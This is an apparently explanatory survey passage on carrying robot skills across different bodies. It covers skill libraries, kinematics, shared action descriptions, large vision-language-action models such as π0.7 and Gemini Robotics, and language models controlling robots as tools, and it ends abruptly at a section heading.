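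A program written for one robot may call functions that another lacks, or aim the gripper at a point the new arm can't reach. ASPIRE passes on its skills as guidance instead of relying on the old program. Lu and colleagues took three skills that ASPIRE had found with a simulated Franka arm and gave each to an agent programming a real two-armed YAM robot for a matching task. The YAM robot had its own cameras, calibration and control functions, so the agent still had to write and debug a program. The table shows how many millions of tokens (short pieces of text) the model processed and how well the finished programs worked.

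| Task | Tokens without skill | Tokens with skill | Success without skill | Success with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 8.7 | 5.1 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Lift a soda can | 61.9 | 6.6 | 13/20 | 19/20 |
| Open and push a drawer | 334.9 | 81.7 | 0/20 | 11/20 |

The skills saved effort on every task and raised success on the two harder ones. But the researchers chose the right skill in advance, so the test doesn't show whether an agent could find it in a large library.

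Another option is to separate the parts of a program that depend on the body from the rest. The RECENT system rewrites only the code that binds a skill to a particular robot. For the mug-packing robot, the order of steps could stay the same while new code replaced "close the fingers around the handle" with a suction grip on the side of the mug.

How much code carries over to a new robot depends on how similar the robots are. *RESET* (2026) passed eight tasks from one robot to three others and compared their finished skill libraries. For a two-armed Franka robot, 94.5% of the functions were identical to another robot's. The LIFT2 robot reused 78.2%. For the Unitree G1 humanoid, 86.7% of the skills were written from scratch, but it averaged 77% success.

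In RESET, every robot received the same simulated version of each task and the same test for success, and these seem to have mattered more than the code. LIFT2 reached 94% on packing a mug and 84% on opening a drawer when it started with only the simulation and the test, but 84% and 70% when it also had the original robot's plan and notes. The G1 did slightly better with the extra material, reaching 80% instead of 74% on the mug and 100% instead of 92% on the drawer. A robot that can practise easily in a reliable simulation may be able to rediscover most of what the notes contain. ASPIRE's guidance was more valuable because its agent debugged on real hardware.

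### Keeping a library useful

More skills don't always help. In ASPIRE's test on unfamiliar tasks, average success rose as the skill library grew, but success on individual tasks fluctuated. On one version of a task with soup and tomato sauce, success was 78% with an empty library, 2% with skills from 50 tasks and 70% with skills from 90. RoboSkill's results were also mixed when agents could use packages from other tasks alongside the one for the current task. First-attempt success improved for three models but fell from 67.5% to 52.5% for Sol.

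ASPIRE tests each skill once, before adding it to the library. Lu and colleagues warn that entries can later become outdated, redundant or misleading, and they recommend retesting them, deleting some and ranking the rest by relevance to the task. As a related safeguard, RoboEvo² compares its new programs and policy with the previous versions after each round, using the same tasks and starting positions, and keeps an update only if success improves.

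A growing library can also help with tasks the agent attempted too early. After ASPIRE had finished the other tasks, Lu and colleagues had it retry five on which it had scored low. Success on two drawer tasks rose from 0% to 52% and 72%, while a microwave task stayed at 0%. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time to debug rather than the larger library.

Commercial skill shops do not yet sell skills that adapt themselves. Jena and colleagues divide the business into building skills, distributing them and adapting them on the buyer's robot. Unitree's UniStore distributes fixed motions. A skill of the kind ASPIRE stores could include an explanation of why a grasp fails and a suggested approach from another side. To use these, the robot would need cameras, an agent to rewrite the program, and a reliable way to tell whether the new grasp had worked. The buyer would also have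 a program that the seller had never tested.

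## Describing actions so that different bodies can share them

A coding agent can read a stored program and rewrite the steps that don't suit a new robot. A neural-network policy is harder to adapt because it outputs a list of numbers, often one target angle for each joint, and the same numbers can move two different arms to different places.

### Why a recorded motion misses

Take an arm that moves in a vertical plane and has two links, of lengths l₁ and l₂. Let θ₁ be the angle of the first link above the horizontal, and θ₂ the angle by which the elbow turns the second link away from the first. The gripper is then at

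x = l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂),

y = l₁ sin θ₁ + l₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

Engineers call this calculation *forward kinematics*. *Inverse kinematics* runs the other way and finds joint angles that reach a given point:

cos θ₂ = (x² + y² − l₁² − l₂²) / (2l₁l₂),

θ₁ = atan2(y, x) − atan2(l₂ sin θ₂, l₁ + l₂ cos θ₂),

where atan2(b, a) is the direction, as an angle, from the origin to the point (a, b).

Suppose a mug is 0.5 m out from the shoulder and 0.5 m up, at (0.5, 0.5). For an arm with two 0.5 m links, cos θ₂ = 0, so the arm reaches the mug with θ₁ = 0° and θ₂ = 90°. The first link lies flat and the second points straight up. A second arm has the same total length, but its links are 0.6 m and 0.4 m. For this arm, cos θ₂ = −0.02/0.48, so it needs θ₁ ≈ 10.6° and θ₂ ≈ 92.4° to reach the mug. If it replays the first arm's 0° and 90°, its gripper goes to (0.6, 0.4), which is 10 cm too far out and 10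 cm too low, a miss of about 14 cm.

Even when a robot knows the right point, it may have to choose between postures or be unable to reach the point. The first arm could also reach the mug with angles of 90° and −90°, which puts its elbow above the shoulder instead of in front of it, and a shelf might block one of these postures. An arm with two 0.3 m links can't reach the mug, because the mug is 0.71 m away.

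### Recording where the tool goes

One remedy is to record the movement of the gripper and let each robot work out its own joint angles. Researchers call this an *end-effector action space*. It can work well between similar arms. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) moved a policy trained on a six-joint UR3 arm to a seven-joint Flexiv arm. The average success rate over six tasks was 63.9% on the UR3 and 62.2% on the Flexiv. The test used no external camera, so the policy had no outside view of the unfamiliar arm.

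Robots may still measure gripper movements along different axes, as the arms in Open X-Embodiment did. One response is to have the network learn these differences from data. According to *Physical AI*, CrossFormer trained on many kinds of robot without manual alignment of their observations or actions. Its data came from Open X-Embodiment, the GNM navigation collection and other sources, according to *The One RING* (2024). But a network that learns each robot's conventions from examples has none for a robot outside its training data.

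The Qwen team at Alibaba argues in its *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) that unaligned data from different robots can interfere when pooled. The team's VLA uses the same template of 80 numbers for every robot. Each of two arms has 29 places: seven for joint positions, nine for the position and orientation of the tool, one for the gripper and twelve for the joints of a hand. The other 22 places are spare and can hold values such as the speed of a wheeled base. A one-armed robot with a gripper leaves most of the template empty, and training ignores the empty places.

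The model describes tool movements from the camera's point of view. Let t be the tool's displacement in its own coordinates, Q its change of orientation, and R the rotation from tool coordinates to camera coordinates. The policy predicts

displacement = Rt, and rotation = RQRᵀ.

A gripper moving right in the picture therefore produces similar numbers whichever way the robot's base faces. The method needs calibrated cameras in both training and use.

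In the main real-robot test, the team fine-tuned one policy on 6,000 demonstrations from a CobotMagic robot and 130 from an ARX robot. The ARX then tried four tasks it had no demonstrations for, ten times each, and succeeded in 55.0% of attempts. A version that strung each robot's numbers together without giving each place a fixed meaning succeeded in 7.5%. A version with the fixed places but without the shared description of tool movements succeeded in 12.5%. Both of these versions succeeded only at putting fruit on a plate.

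In a harder simulated test, the model was fine-tuned on one robot, the AgileX, and run on three others. The table gives success rates with actions described as joint angles and as camera-based tool movements.

| Robot | Joint angles | Tool movements |
|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 37.6% | 42.9% |
| UR5 | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Franka Panda | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Average | 14.5% | 23.9% |

The policy scored higher on robots that more closely resemble the AgileX. The ARX has a similar shape and reach, while the Franka has an extra joint and a longer reach. None of the three robots appeared in the fine-tuning data, but the model's pretraining data included ARX, UR and Franka arms. A shared way of describing tool movements helped most on the UR5, but the policy still failed on the Franka more than nine times in ten.

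### Using the geometry of each robot

Manufacturers usually supply a file that describes how a robot's links and joints fit together, often in Unified Robot Description Format (URDF). Software can use this file to calculate how any joint command would move the tool. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) use that calculation in *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation* to turn one robot's demonstrations into training examples for another.

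An encoder E turns the demonstrating robot's joint command q into a shared code, and each robot has a decoder D that turns codes into its own joint commands. Write F for a robot's forward kinematics, s for the demonstrating robot and b for another. Training pushes the two tools towards the same place:

F_b(D_b(E_s(q))) ≈ F_s(q).

In the two-link example, the recorded angles of 0° and 90° become the target (0.5, 0.5). The software checks whether the second arm can reach this target and skips the example if it finds no solution. Otherwise, training penalizes the second arm's decoder for missing the target by 14 cm and can steer it towards 10.6° and 92.4°, although nobody recorded those angles.

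Without this cross-robot penalty, each decoder still reproduced its own robot's commands accurately, but when it decoded another robot's movement, the tool was off by 302 mm. The penalty cut that error to 4.4 mm. Evidently, sharing a network doesn't ensure that a code has the same physical meaning for every robot.

Li and colleagues then tested pairings of a known robot and a known task that had not appeared together in training. With π0.5 as the policy, their full method succeeded 33.6% of the time in one simulator, compared with 17.0% for training on joint commands alone. The same policy succeeded about 97% of the time on pairings it had practised. Moving the tool to within a few millimetres of its target is therefore not enough, because the policy must still decide from its camera images when and where to act. A simpler approach, in which the policy predicts tool positions and a solver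 finds the joint angles, came within about 5 percentage points of the full method on the two other policies tested.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report*, give the description file to the policy itself. Two files can describe the same joint with different axes, so software first converts them to one convention. Every joint then turns about or slides along its own z-axis, and every tool points outwards along z. This changes the labels but not how the robot physically moves.

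The policy receives the rewritten description along with the instruction, calibrated camera images and current joint positions, and predicts where the body's parts will move. It treats the body as a graph with a node for each joint, so the format can describe a single arm or a 31-node humanoid.

The main transfer test used two similar robots, Piper and Piper-X. They have the same cameras and number of joint values, so the size of a policy's inputs doesn't identify the robot. HoloBrain-0.5's training data included Piper-X doing other tasks, but demonstrations of the five test tasks came only from Piper. HoloBrain-0.5 scored 63.28% on Piper-X, compared with 17.44% for π0.5, with credit given for partly completed tasks. HoloBrain-0.5's scores on individual tasks ranged from 38.1% for putting an object in a bag to 91.5% for putting objects in a basket. The two models also differ in design and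 pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the description file.

### Showing the policy a familiar robot

Two robots look different even when they make the same tool movement. *UniLatent* (2026) points out that a new arm may hide different parts of the scene and that its gripper looks different at the moment of contact. A policy trained on images of one arm may therefore misread images of another.

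*Mirage* (2024) dealt with the problem by editing the camera images as the new robot worked, replacing it with the robot the policy was trained on, in the matching position. The policy chose actions as if it were still controlling the original robot, and the new robot carried them out. The system also had to allow for differences in how the two arms respond to a command. Mirage worked across several arms and grippers with little loss of performance, but it was tested on similar arms with two-jaw grippers.

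SkelWAM replaces every robot, including the one in the training data, with the same kind of stick figure. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SkelWAM*, mark six evenly spaced points along the centre of the arm, from p₀ at the base to p₅ at the tool. With L as the length of the line through them, the shared description is

z = [(p₀ − p₅)/L, …, (p₄ − p₅)/L, tool position, tool orientation, gripper].

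The first five entries take 15 numbers and describe the arm's posture regardless of its size. The tool's position takes three numbers, its orientation six and the gripper one, for a total of 25. The same skeleton appears in the policy's camera images, where software has erased the real arm and filled in the background. The policy predicts the next 32 skeletons, and a separate decoder for each robot finds joint movements to match. The decoder gives priority to the tool's position and follows the arm's posture only as far as the robot's body allows.

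SkelWAM learned from simulated demonstrations on a Franka arm and was tested on ten other bodies, with ten trials of each of ten tasks per body. It succeeded in 43.3% of the 1,000 attempts. The next best system reached 7.1%, though the systems had different pretraining. SkelWAM succeeded 59% of the time on one of the ten bodies, a continuum arm that bends along its length like an elephant's trunk and has no elbow to compare with the Franka's.

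Success varied widely, even between related robots. It was 62% on a UR10e and 13% on the smaller UR5e from the same manufacturer. Some kinds of task also transferred much better than others, with success of about 61% on two of the four task groups and 15% and 18% on the other two.

When Niu and colleagues trained the policy on ordinary images instead of skeleton images, it failed in every trial on the new bodies. Making the decoder ignore the arm's posture lowered success only from 43.3% to 40.9%. The skeleton therefore seems to help mostly through its effect on the policy's input and what the policy learns, rather than by making the new arm copy the old one's shape.

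An adaptation of Mirage scored 0.4% in these tests, the same as the policy it was built on. This is weak evidence about the original system, because the adaptation used a different policy and many of the robots were less alike than those in the 2024 experiments. The simulator also gave SkelWAM exact outlines of the robot and clean views of the background behind it, an advantage that real robots lack. The researchers ran a policy from a JAKA arm on a physical continuum arm for three tasks but reported no success rates.

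### Sharing the points of contact

A tool position says little to a hand with five fingers, which has many ways of holding something at the same spot. Wang, Jin and Fang (2026), in *KITE*, describe an action by where the robot should touch the object. At each moment the description is a set of pairs

c = {(x₁, n₁), (x₂, n₂), …},

where x is a point of contact and n is the direction in which the robot's surface faces there. Nothing in the set says which finger should make the contact. An encoder compresses it into a code z of fixed length, since ordinary policies can't easily output sets that vary in size.

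The system then has two separate jobs to learn:

1. A policy learns from demonstrations which code should come next. It sees the objects and the previous code, but not the joints of the demonstrating robot.
2. A decoder for each robot learns how to produce the contacts. Software puts a model of the robot in random poses, picks points on its surface and calculates where they are. It then shifts the joints slightly, and the decoder learns to bring the chosen points back.

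The second job needs only the robot's kinematic model, with no demonstrations or objects. To add a new hand, the researchers trained the decoders for ten hours on one graphics card and left the existing policy unchanged. The hand then placed objects successfully in 80% of simulated trials.

Across twelve combinations of task and target robot in simulation, KITE averaged 86.4% success. In the most unusual test, it used demonstrations from a five-fingered hand to control a gripper and a separate stick, which together held a bottle and pressed its pump in 92% of trials. A physical five-fingered Wuji hand learned from a gripper, another robot hand and recordings of a human hand. It succeeded in six to eight of ten trials on each task.

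The decoder works best when it starts near the poses used in its training. When Wang and colleagues gave it the contacts from recorded demonstrations, it placed objects successfully 85% of the time from the usual starting position, but only 57% of the time from 30 cm away. The kinematic model also treats the robot as rigid, so it doesn't account for soft finger pads or slack in the tendons that pull the fingers.

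### Learning the shared description from data

Tool positions, skeletons and contacts are all descriptions that researchers chose in advance. *BooST* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a small vocabulary of movements from 76,000 recordings of a Franka arm. One encoder takes the instruction and images from before and after a short movement, while another takes the movement itself. Both map their inputs to codes from the same codebook, and the system learns by reconstructing the arm's actions from the chosen code.

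For a new robot, a small policy learns to pick a suitable code and turn it into that robot's own commands. The Franka recordings used joint speeds and the new robot, a UR3, used tool positions, so the old commands would not have worked on it. On all four UR3 tasks, BooST did better than the other methods tested. It still needed five UR3 demonstrations of each task, and the researchers warn that it can struggle with precise movements towards or away from the camera and with large changes of viewpoint.

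*CIALLO* (2026) separates learning about the body from learning the task. After pretraining on eight kinds of robot, it adapts to a new one from a recording of at most ten seconds, changing only the values that represent the body. With 20 demonstrations per task, it averaged 76.7% across two real arms, compared with 70.0% for a fully fine-tuned π0. A robot can apparently learn how its own commands work in seconds, but a person still has to spend some time demonstrating each new task.

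### What the new body lacks

All these methods assume that the new robot can physically do the job in roughly the same way. In Qwen-RobotManip's template, a robot with a simple gripper leaves the twelve places for hand joints empty. Training ignores those places, which keeps the robot from learning something false from them but doesn't teach it how to do the job without fingers. KITE can assign a contact to a different finger, or even to a stick, but it can't handle a task that needs three contacts at once if the robot can make only two.

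A missing sense is harder to notice. Suppose the old robot's touch sensors detected a mug starting to slip, and it tightened its grip. The recording may show the gripper closing, but a robot without touch sensors won't get the signal to do the same. KITE describes where each contact is and its direction but not its force, and SkelWAM's 25 numbers include no touch readings. None of the experiments above measured what happens when a skill moves from a robot with touch sensors to one without them.

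Both arms in the two-link example can reach (0.5, 0.5), but an arm also needs enough strength to hold a load there. To hold a 2 kg box, each shoulder must supply a torque of about 2 × 9.8 × 0.5 ≈ 10 newton-metres, plus whatever the arm's own weight requires. An arm with a weaker motor could follow the recorded path without a load but fail once it picked up the box.

A legged robot also has to avoid falling over as it reaches. For the Unitree G1 humanoid, Lin and colleagues used a separate controller to track whole-body movements and trained HoloBrain-0.5 further on demonstrations from the G1. HoloBrain-0.5 then averaged 70.24% progress on three tasks, but only 27.73% on handing a bag of clothes to a person.

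Wang and colleagues acknowledge that KITE carries over the old robot's strategies but doesn't invent new ones to suit the new body. The packing firm's suction-cup robot would still have to get its new grip from fresh demonstrations, practice or rewritten code, as in RECENT.

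## How well large robot models transfer skills to other hardware

The methods above use tool positions, skeletons or contacts to specify how two bodies correspond. Developers of the largest robot models rely more on the amount and variety of their data. They train one VLA on many robots, then test whether it can do a job on a robot that supplied no recordings of that job. Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind both report successes in such "zero-shot" tests, but tests with that label can differ greatly in difficulty.

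### What a transfer claim has to specify

Let D be the set of pairs (b, t) in the training data, where b is a body and t is a task that this body performed. A test of body b* on task t* can be new in three ways:

- *New combination:* D contains b* with other tasks and t* with other bodies, but never the two together.
- *New body:* D contains t* on other bodies but nothing at all from b*.
- *New task:* D contains b* but no recording of t* on any body.

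Transferring a task to a robot the model has trained on is usually easier than transferring it to a new robot, because the model has already learned how the robot responds to commands and how its gripper looks on camera. Lin and colleagues tested the easier case by moving tasks from Piper to Piper-X, whereas Niu and colleagues tested transfer to new robots.

The number of demonstrations of the target task t* on the target body b* matters just as much. A model may have trained on some of these demonstrations even before a test that developers label "unseen". In the *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026), the model trains on the target task before the "unseen" tests, which change the individual robot, the workspace or the placement of the objects. Even with that training, success on the AgiBot G2 fell from 58% in the seen setting to 24% in the unseen one.

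Finally, a claim of transfer should include the rate of complete success as well as any score for partial progress. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports a test of π0.5 on a laboratory's own robot, with no further training. The arm reached the correct coloured cube in 80% of trials but never picked one up. A progress score would have counted this as partial transfer. The researchers suspect that the gripper and the position of the overhead camera differed from those in π0.5's training data.

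### π0.7: familiar robots, unfamiliar combinations

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence released a VLA with about 5 billion parameters, trained on one-armed, two-armed, fixed and mobile robots. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) explains how the model learns from recordings that vary widely in quality, including failures and attempts by policies trained with Recap. Each recording can carry labels for its length, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies a fast attempt with quality 5 and no mistakes. Recap's "Advantage: positive" input works in a similar way.

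The prompt can also include *subgoal images*, which show what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. A separate model generates them from the current camera views and the next instruction, such as "open the fridge door". It makes new images when the instruction changes or after four seconds, while the robot keeps moving. Ai and colleagues think the images help with transfer because they can show the new robot using a suitable grasp, even if nobody has recorded that robot doing the task.

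The transfer tests ranged from moving objects around to folding cloth. All the robots had two-jaw grippers.

| Task | Robots that supplied the task data | Test robot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several, including mobile and one-armed robots | Small two-armed robot | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack; nesting food containers | Two-armed UR5e | Small two-armed robot | π0.5 did very poorly; π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
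| Putting shirts in a grocery bag | Small two-armed robot | One-armed UR5e | π0.7 did much better than the earlier models |
| Folding towels and T-shirts | Small two-armed robot | Two-armed UR5e | π0.7 succeeded, and did better with subgoal images |

The UR5e is an industrial arm, much longer and heavier than the small robot's arms. In the two-armed version, the arms stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and they receive 20 commands per second instead of 50. But the backpack and container data came from this version, so only the combination of this robot and shirt folding was new.

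For shirt folding, Ai and colleagues compared the policy with ten of Physical Intelligence's most experienced remote-control operators. The operators averaged 375 hours of practice across all robots, but none had folded a shirt with the two-armed UR5e. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. Evaluators gave one point for each of three folds and up to three points for the finished shirt, and counted only a full six as success.

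| | Progress | Success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 85.6% | 80% |
| Operators, first attempts on this robot | 90.9% | 80.6% |

The result shows that the firm could get a useful folding policy for a heavy industrial arm from data that operators recorded on a lighter, cheaper one. It doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as a person who knows the robot. The human success rate of about 80% comes from only 30 attempts, so the true rate could be roughly 63% to 90%. The operators also had trouble because the UR5e is hard to steer precisely, and practice would probably help.

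### When the new robot works differently

KITE could only reproduce the same strategy with different fingers, but π0.7 sometimes switched to a new strategy. When operators bagged shirts with the small two-armed robot, they held the bag open with one arm and put the shirt in with the other. The one-armed UR5e couldn't copy this, so π0.7 used the arm's greater reach to pick up each shirt and put it straight into the bag.

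When folding cloth, operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 instead grasped the cloth from directly above, which suits the way that robot's arms are mounted.

Ai and colleagues call these strategies emergent, meaning that nobody specifically trained the model to make the change. But parts of them may have been in the data, because the UR5e had picked things up in other tasks, where vertical grasps may have been common. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to establish which behaviours are truly new with such a large dataset, and that the model may be recombining old ones. Recombination would still be useful to the packing firm, but it would give less assurance that the model could adapt to a robot whose usual movements are absent from the data.

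The experiments also make the case for shared action formats less clear. π0.7 controlled the robots through joint angles, because Physical Intelligence's tests with earlier models had found no clear advantage in using tool movements. Tool movements had worked better in the Qwen team's test. The results may differ because π0.7 had other recordings from the test robots and could learn from them what each joint command does.

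Ai and colleagues put the success rate of large robot models at 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot, compared with over 90% for many familiar tasks.

### Motion transfer in Gemini Robotics 1.5

Google DeepMind reported transfer between quite different robots in September 2025. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a VLA that controls three robots with the same weights: ALOHA, a two-armed research robot; a pair of Franka arms; and Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik. The developers trained it with a method they call *motion transfer*, which is meant to align the robots' movements and extract what they have in common. The technical report explains the method's purpose but not its steps.

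To test transfer, the developers gave each robot tasks that had been demonstrated only on another robot. ALOHA attempted tasks from the Franka data, while the Franka arms and Apollo attempted tasks from the ALOHA data. Models trained on a single robot did poorly. The developers then compared the effects of adding data from the other robots and adding motion transfer.

| Robot | Its own data | Effect of other robots' data | Further effect of motion transfer |
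|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Large amount | Small | Clear improvement |
| Franka pair | Moderate amount | Improvement | Further improvement |
| Apollo | Small amount | Largest improvement of the three | Smaller improvement |

The technical report suggests that motion transfer may work less well between very different bodies, such as a humanoid and a pair of table-mounted arms. But Apollo, the humanoid, also had the least data of its own, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its shape from that of having little data.

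### Gemini Robotics 2: from table-top arms to a whole humanoid

Earlier Gemini Robotics models moved only a humanoid's upper body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a model that also makes the robot walk, crouch and stretch. In one demonstration, the Apollo 2 humanoid walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it to some shelves and put it in a bin on the bottom shelf.

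The same Gemini Robotics 2 weights controlled both a two-armed Franka robot with grippers and the Apollo 2 humanoid with two different kinds of hand. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives the success rates from Google DeepMind's charts.

| Body | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 with Inspire hands | Picking up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Picking up from a table | 68.4% |
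| | Picking up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 with SharpaWave hands | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Sealing a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo with Robotiq gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Sorting tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General pick and place | 74.2% |

The floor is probably the hardest of the three heights because the humanoid has to bend or crouch without losing its balance. The same hand succeeds far more often at unscrewing the light bulb than at screwing it in, perhaps because only screwing it in requires lining up the thread. The figures for hands and grippers come from different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable.

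These results show that one model can operate several bodies, but they don't measure how much training on one body improves performance on another. A robot could reach the same scores using only demonstrations from its own hardware. A test of transfer would have to withhold those demonstrations, as the Gemini Robotics 1.5 experiments did.

### On-Device 2: learning a new robot from examples

Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot's own computer. According to Parada, it can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The company demonstrated it on the Dexmate, SO101 and Trossen robots, which differ widely in shape, sensors and number of joints. This is not zero-shot transfer, because the model needs examples to adapt to each new body.

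Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), gives results for two robots that the model had not been trained on before this extra training. The table shows success with the smallest and largest amounts of data tested.

| Robot | On-Device 1 | On-Device 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SO101 | 0.0% → 6.7% | 6.7% → 53.3% |
| Dexmate | 13.3% → 33.3% | 24.4% → 75.6% |

The newer model improved far more with additional examples. But even at its best on SO101, it failed in nearly half of its attempts, and the published curves measure data in hours per task. The packing firm could expect to teach a new two-armed robot a few jobs quickly, but these results don't show that the robot would also learn jobs the firm hadn't demonstrated.

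According to the model card, On-Device 2 has limited ability to handle unfamiliar tasks or control robots with many joints. Most of its testing involved two-armed robots standing in place. Even a few hours of practice is a lot by human standards. In The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, DeepMind robotics director Kanishka Rao compares this with people, who adjust after one or two mistakes.

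### Learning from videos of people

A person can also be the source body. Videos show how people use objects, but they contain no robot commands, and a human hand looks and moves differently from a gripper. Both π0.7 and the model that generates its subgoal images were trained on first-person videos of people as well as robot data.

Some of π0.7's new abilities may come from these videos. In one experiment, a person coached the robot through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer by speaking steps such as "open the air fryer". The robot data contained no recordings of this task, but similar appliances appeared in the human videos and in outside datasets. Earlier models did very poorly with the same coaching. Ai and colleagues then trained a second policy on the coach's instructions so that the robot could prompt itself, and the robot performed about as well as it had with the coach.

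None of these experiments compared π0.7 with a version trained without human video, so it is unknown what the videos contributed. Ai and colleagues did test variety in the robot data, and found that removing the 20% with the most diverse tasks hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random 20%. HoloBrain-0.5 also includes human recordings in its more than 10,000 hours of training data, but its overall scores don't show what the recordings add.

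### Which differences still need new data

Large models can now often transfer skills to an arm with a different length, weight and mounting, provided that the arm has a two-jaw gripper and the model has trained on other tasks done by the same robot. They can also transfer simple tasks from two arms to one. With a success rate of 60–80%, a transferred policy could give the firm a good starting point for corrections and practice, but it is not reliable enough for unsupervised work.

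Skills transfer less well to a body with no previous data. In simulation, a version of π0.5 averaged 90.8% on the ten tasks it had trained on, but scored 51.6% on one set of tasks when the researchers changed the robot's body. The number of joints doesn't reliably predict how much a policy's performance will drop. SkelWAM's success rate on seven-joint arms ranged from 19% to 62%, while its average scores for industrial, lightweight and other jointed arms differed much less.

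Training on demonstrations from the new robot can make up much of the difference, though how much depends on the model. After a limited number of demonstrations, HoloBrain-0.5 reached 70.24% progress on the Unitree G1, a humanoid absent from its pretraining data, while π0.5 averaged 11.00% on the same tasks. On less unusual robots, also after training on demonstrations from each, HoloBrain-0.5 reached 89.2% with a single Franka arm and 92.94% with a mobile two-armed robot. Results can also vary widely between tasks that seem similar. After RhinoVLA was adapted to the Galbot G1, a robot absent from its pretraining, it put a red bag in the correct bin every time, but a black fan in 40% of attempts and white foam in 20%.

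Replacing only a robot's hand or gripper may become easier. *Cloak* (2026) hides that part from the VLA's camera view, so that a new one doesn't look unfamiliar. The policy put a block in a bowl with a five-fingered Sharpa hand and folded a towel with a gripper it had not trained on. In the same tests, a policy with a shared, language-based description of actions failed to grasp the block. The researchers conclude that the unfamiliar camera view was a bigger obstacle than the format of the commands.

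However, placing a block requires little independent finger movement. Gemini Robotics 2 fails more than half the time at tying a bag or sealing a ziplock, even with a hand it was trained on, so transfer is not yet the main difficulty for these tasks.

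## Language models that operate robots as tools

A VLA learns to move robots by training on recordings of robots. General-purpose language models such as Claude and GPT-6 Astra can also operate a robot as a tool, the way they use a calculator or a web browser. *Robot-Use Agents* (Phillip Isola, 2026) compares the model to a puppeteer and the robot body to a puppet.

Most robots already have an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software read their sensors and command their motors. The harness sends the latest camera images and sensor readings to the model, which usually runs in the cloud. The model returns a command or a program, the harness passes it to the robot, and the cycle repeats. To change bodies, a developer connects the harness to another robot's API and gives the model a description of the new commands. The packing firm could use one model for both its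 two-armed robot and its suction-cup robot without training it on either.

### Changing robots by changing a description

Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues (2026), in *RACAS*, tested this idea on a wheeled robot, a jointed limb and an underwater vehicle. Each robot needs three text files, which describe its body and sensors, list the actions it can take, and state the task. The rest of the system stays the same:

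1. A language model called the Controller writes a question about the scene, based on the task and what has happened so far.
2. For each camera, an image-and-text model called a Monitor answers the question in words.
3. The Controller reads the answers and picks one action from the list, such as "move forwards".
4. The robot carries out the action.
5. A third model, the Memory Curator, rewrites a short record of the surroundings, the robot's position and the results of earlier actions.

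The robots had to find a target that started out of view, and all except the limb also had to approach it. They succeeded on every task. The table compares the average number of actions they took with the minimum needed if the system had known where the target was.

| Robot | Actions on the list | Average used | Fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jointed limb | 9 | 9.6 | 3 |
| Wheeled robot, simulated | 4 | 16.4 | 10 |
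| Wheeled robot, real | 4 | 25.8 | 7 |
| Underwater vehicle, small tank | 6 | 14.0 | 5 |
| Underwater vehicle, large pool | 6 | 19.2 | About 5 |

The robots used most of the extra actions to search for the target. Once it came into view, they headed almost straight for it. The system took one action every 5 to 10 seconds, so the real wheeled robot needed roughly two to four minutes.

None of the tasks involved grasping. The Monitors also had no depth measurements, so the system sometimes misjudged the risk of a collision. Someone still had to write the software that turns "move forwards" into wheel speeds on one robot and thruster commands on another, so a text description is enough for a new body only if the robot already accepts commands at a suitable level.

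### Four levels of control

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) compared such levels directly in *Claude plays robotics*. They tested twelve language models in July 2026 with Embody, Anthropic's set of robot tasks.

| Level | What the language model produces | What works out the individual movements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Motor or gripper commands, one at a time | The language model |
| Controller code | A program that turns sensor readings into commands | The program |
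| Training a controller | A reward, a network design and a training schedule | The newly trained policy |
| Supervision | Instructions to a pretrained policy, or changes to its actions | Mainly the pretrained policy |

The level of control matters partly because language models are slow. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's motors directly in real time would take about 83 commands per second. Without extended reasoning, the models issued 0.2 to 0.4 per second. With a high reasoning setting, a reply from Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds.

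A simple model of balancing shows the effect of this delay. Imagine a weight on top of a pole, at height h = 0.7 m, that starts at rest with a small lean θ₀. While the lean remains small, its size after t seconds is

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g) ≈ 0.27 seconds

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 83 commands per second, the lean grows by about 0.1% between commands. At 0.4 commands per second, the formula gives growth of nearly 6,000 times, so a lean of a hundredth of a degree would be enough to bring the pole down before the next command.

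Berman and colleagues paused the simulation of legged robots while the language model worked on its reply, so their results for direct control show what the models could do if they were much faster. A program or trained policy avoids most of the delay because it can run on a nearby computer after the language model has finished writing or training it. An arm bolted to a table also tolerates delay better than a legged robot, since it doesn't fall over while waiting.

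### Anthropic's results in July 2026

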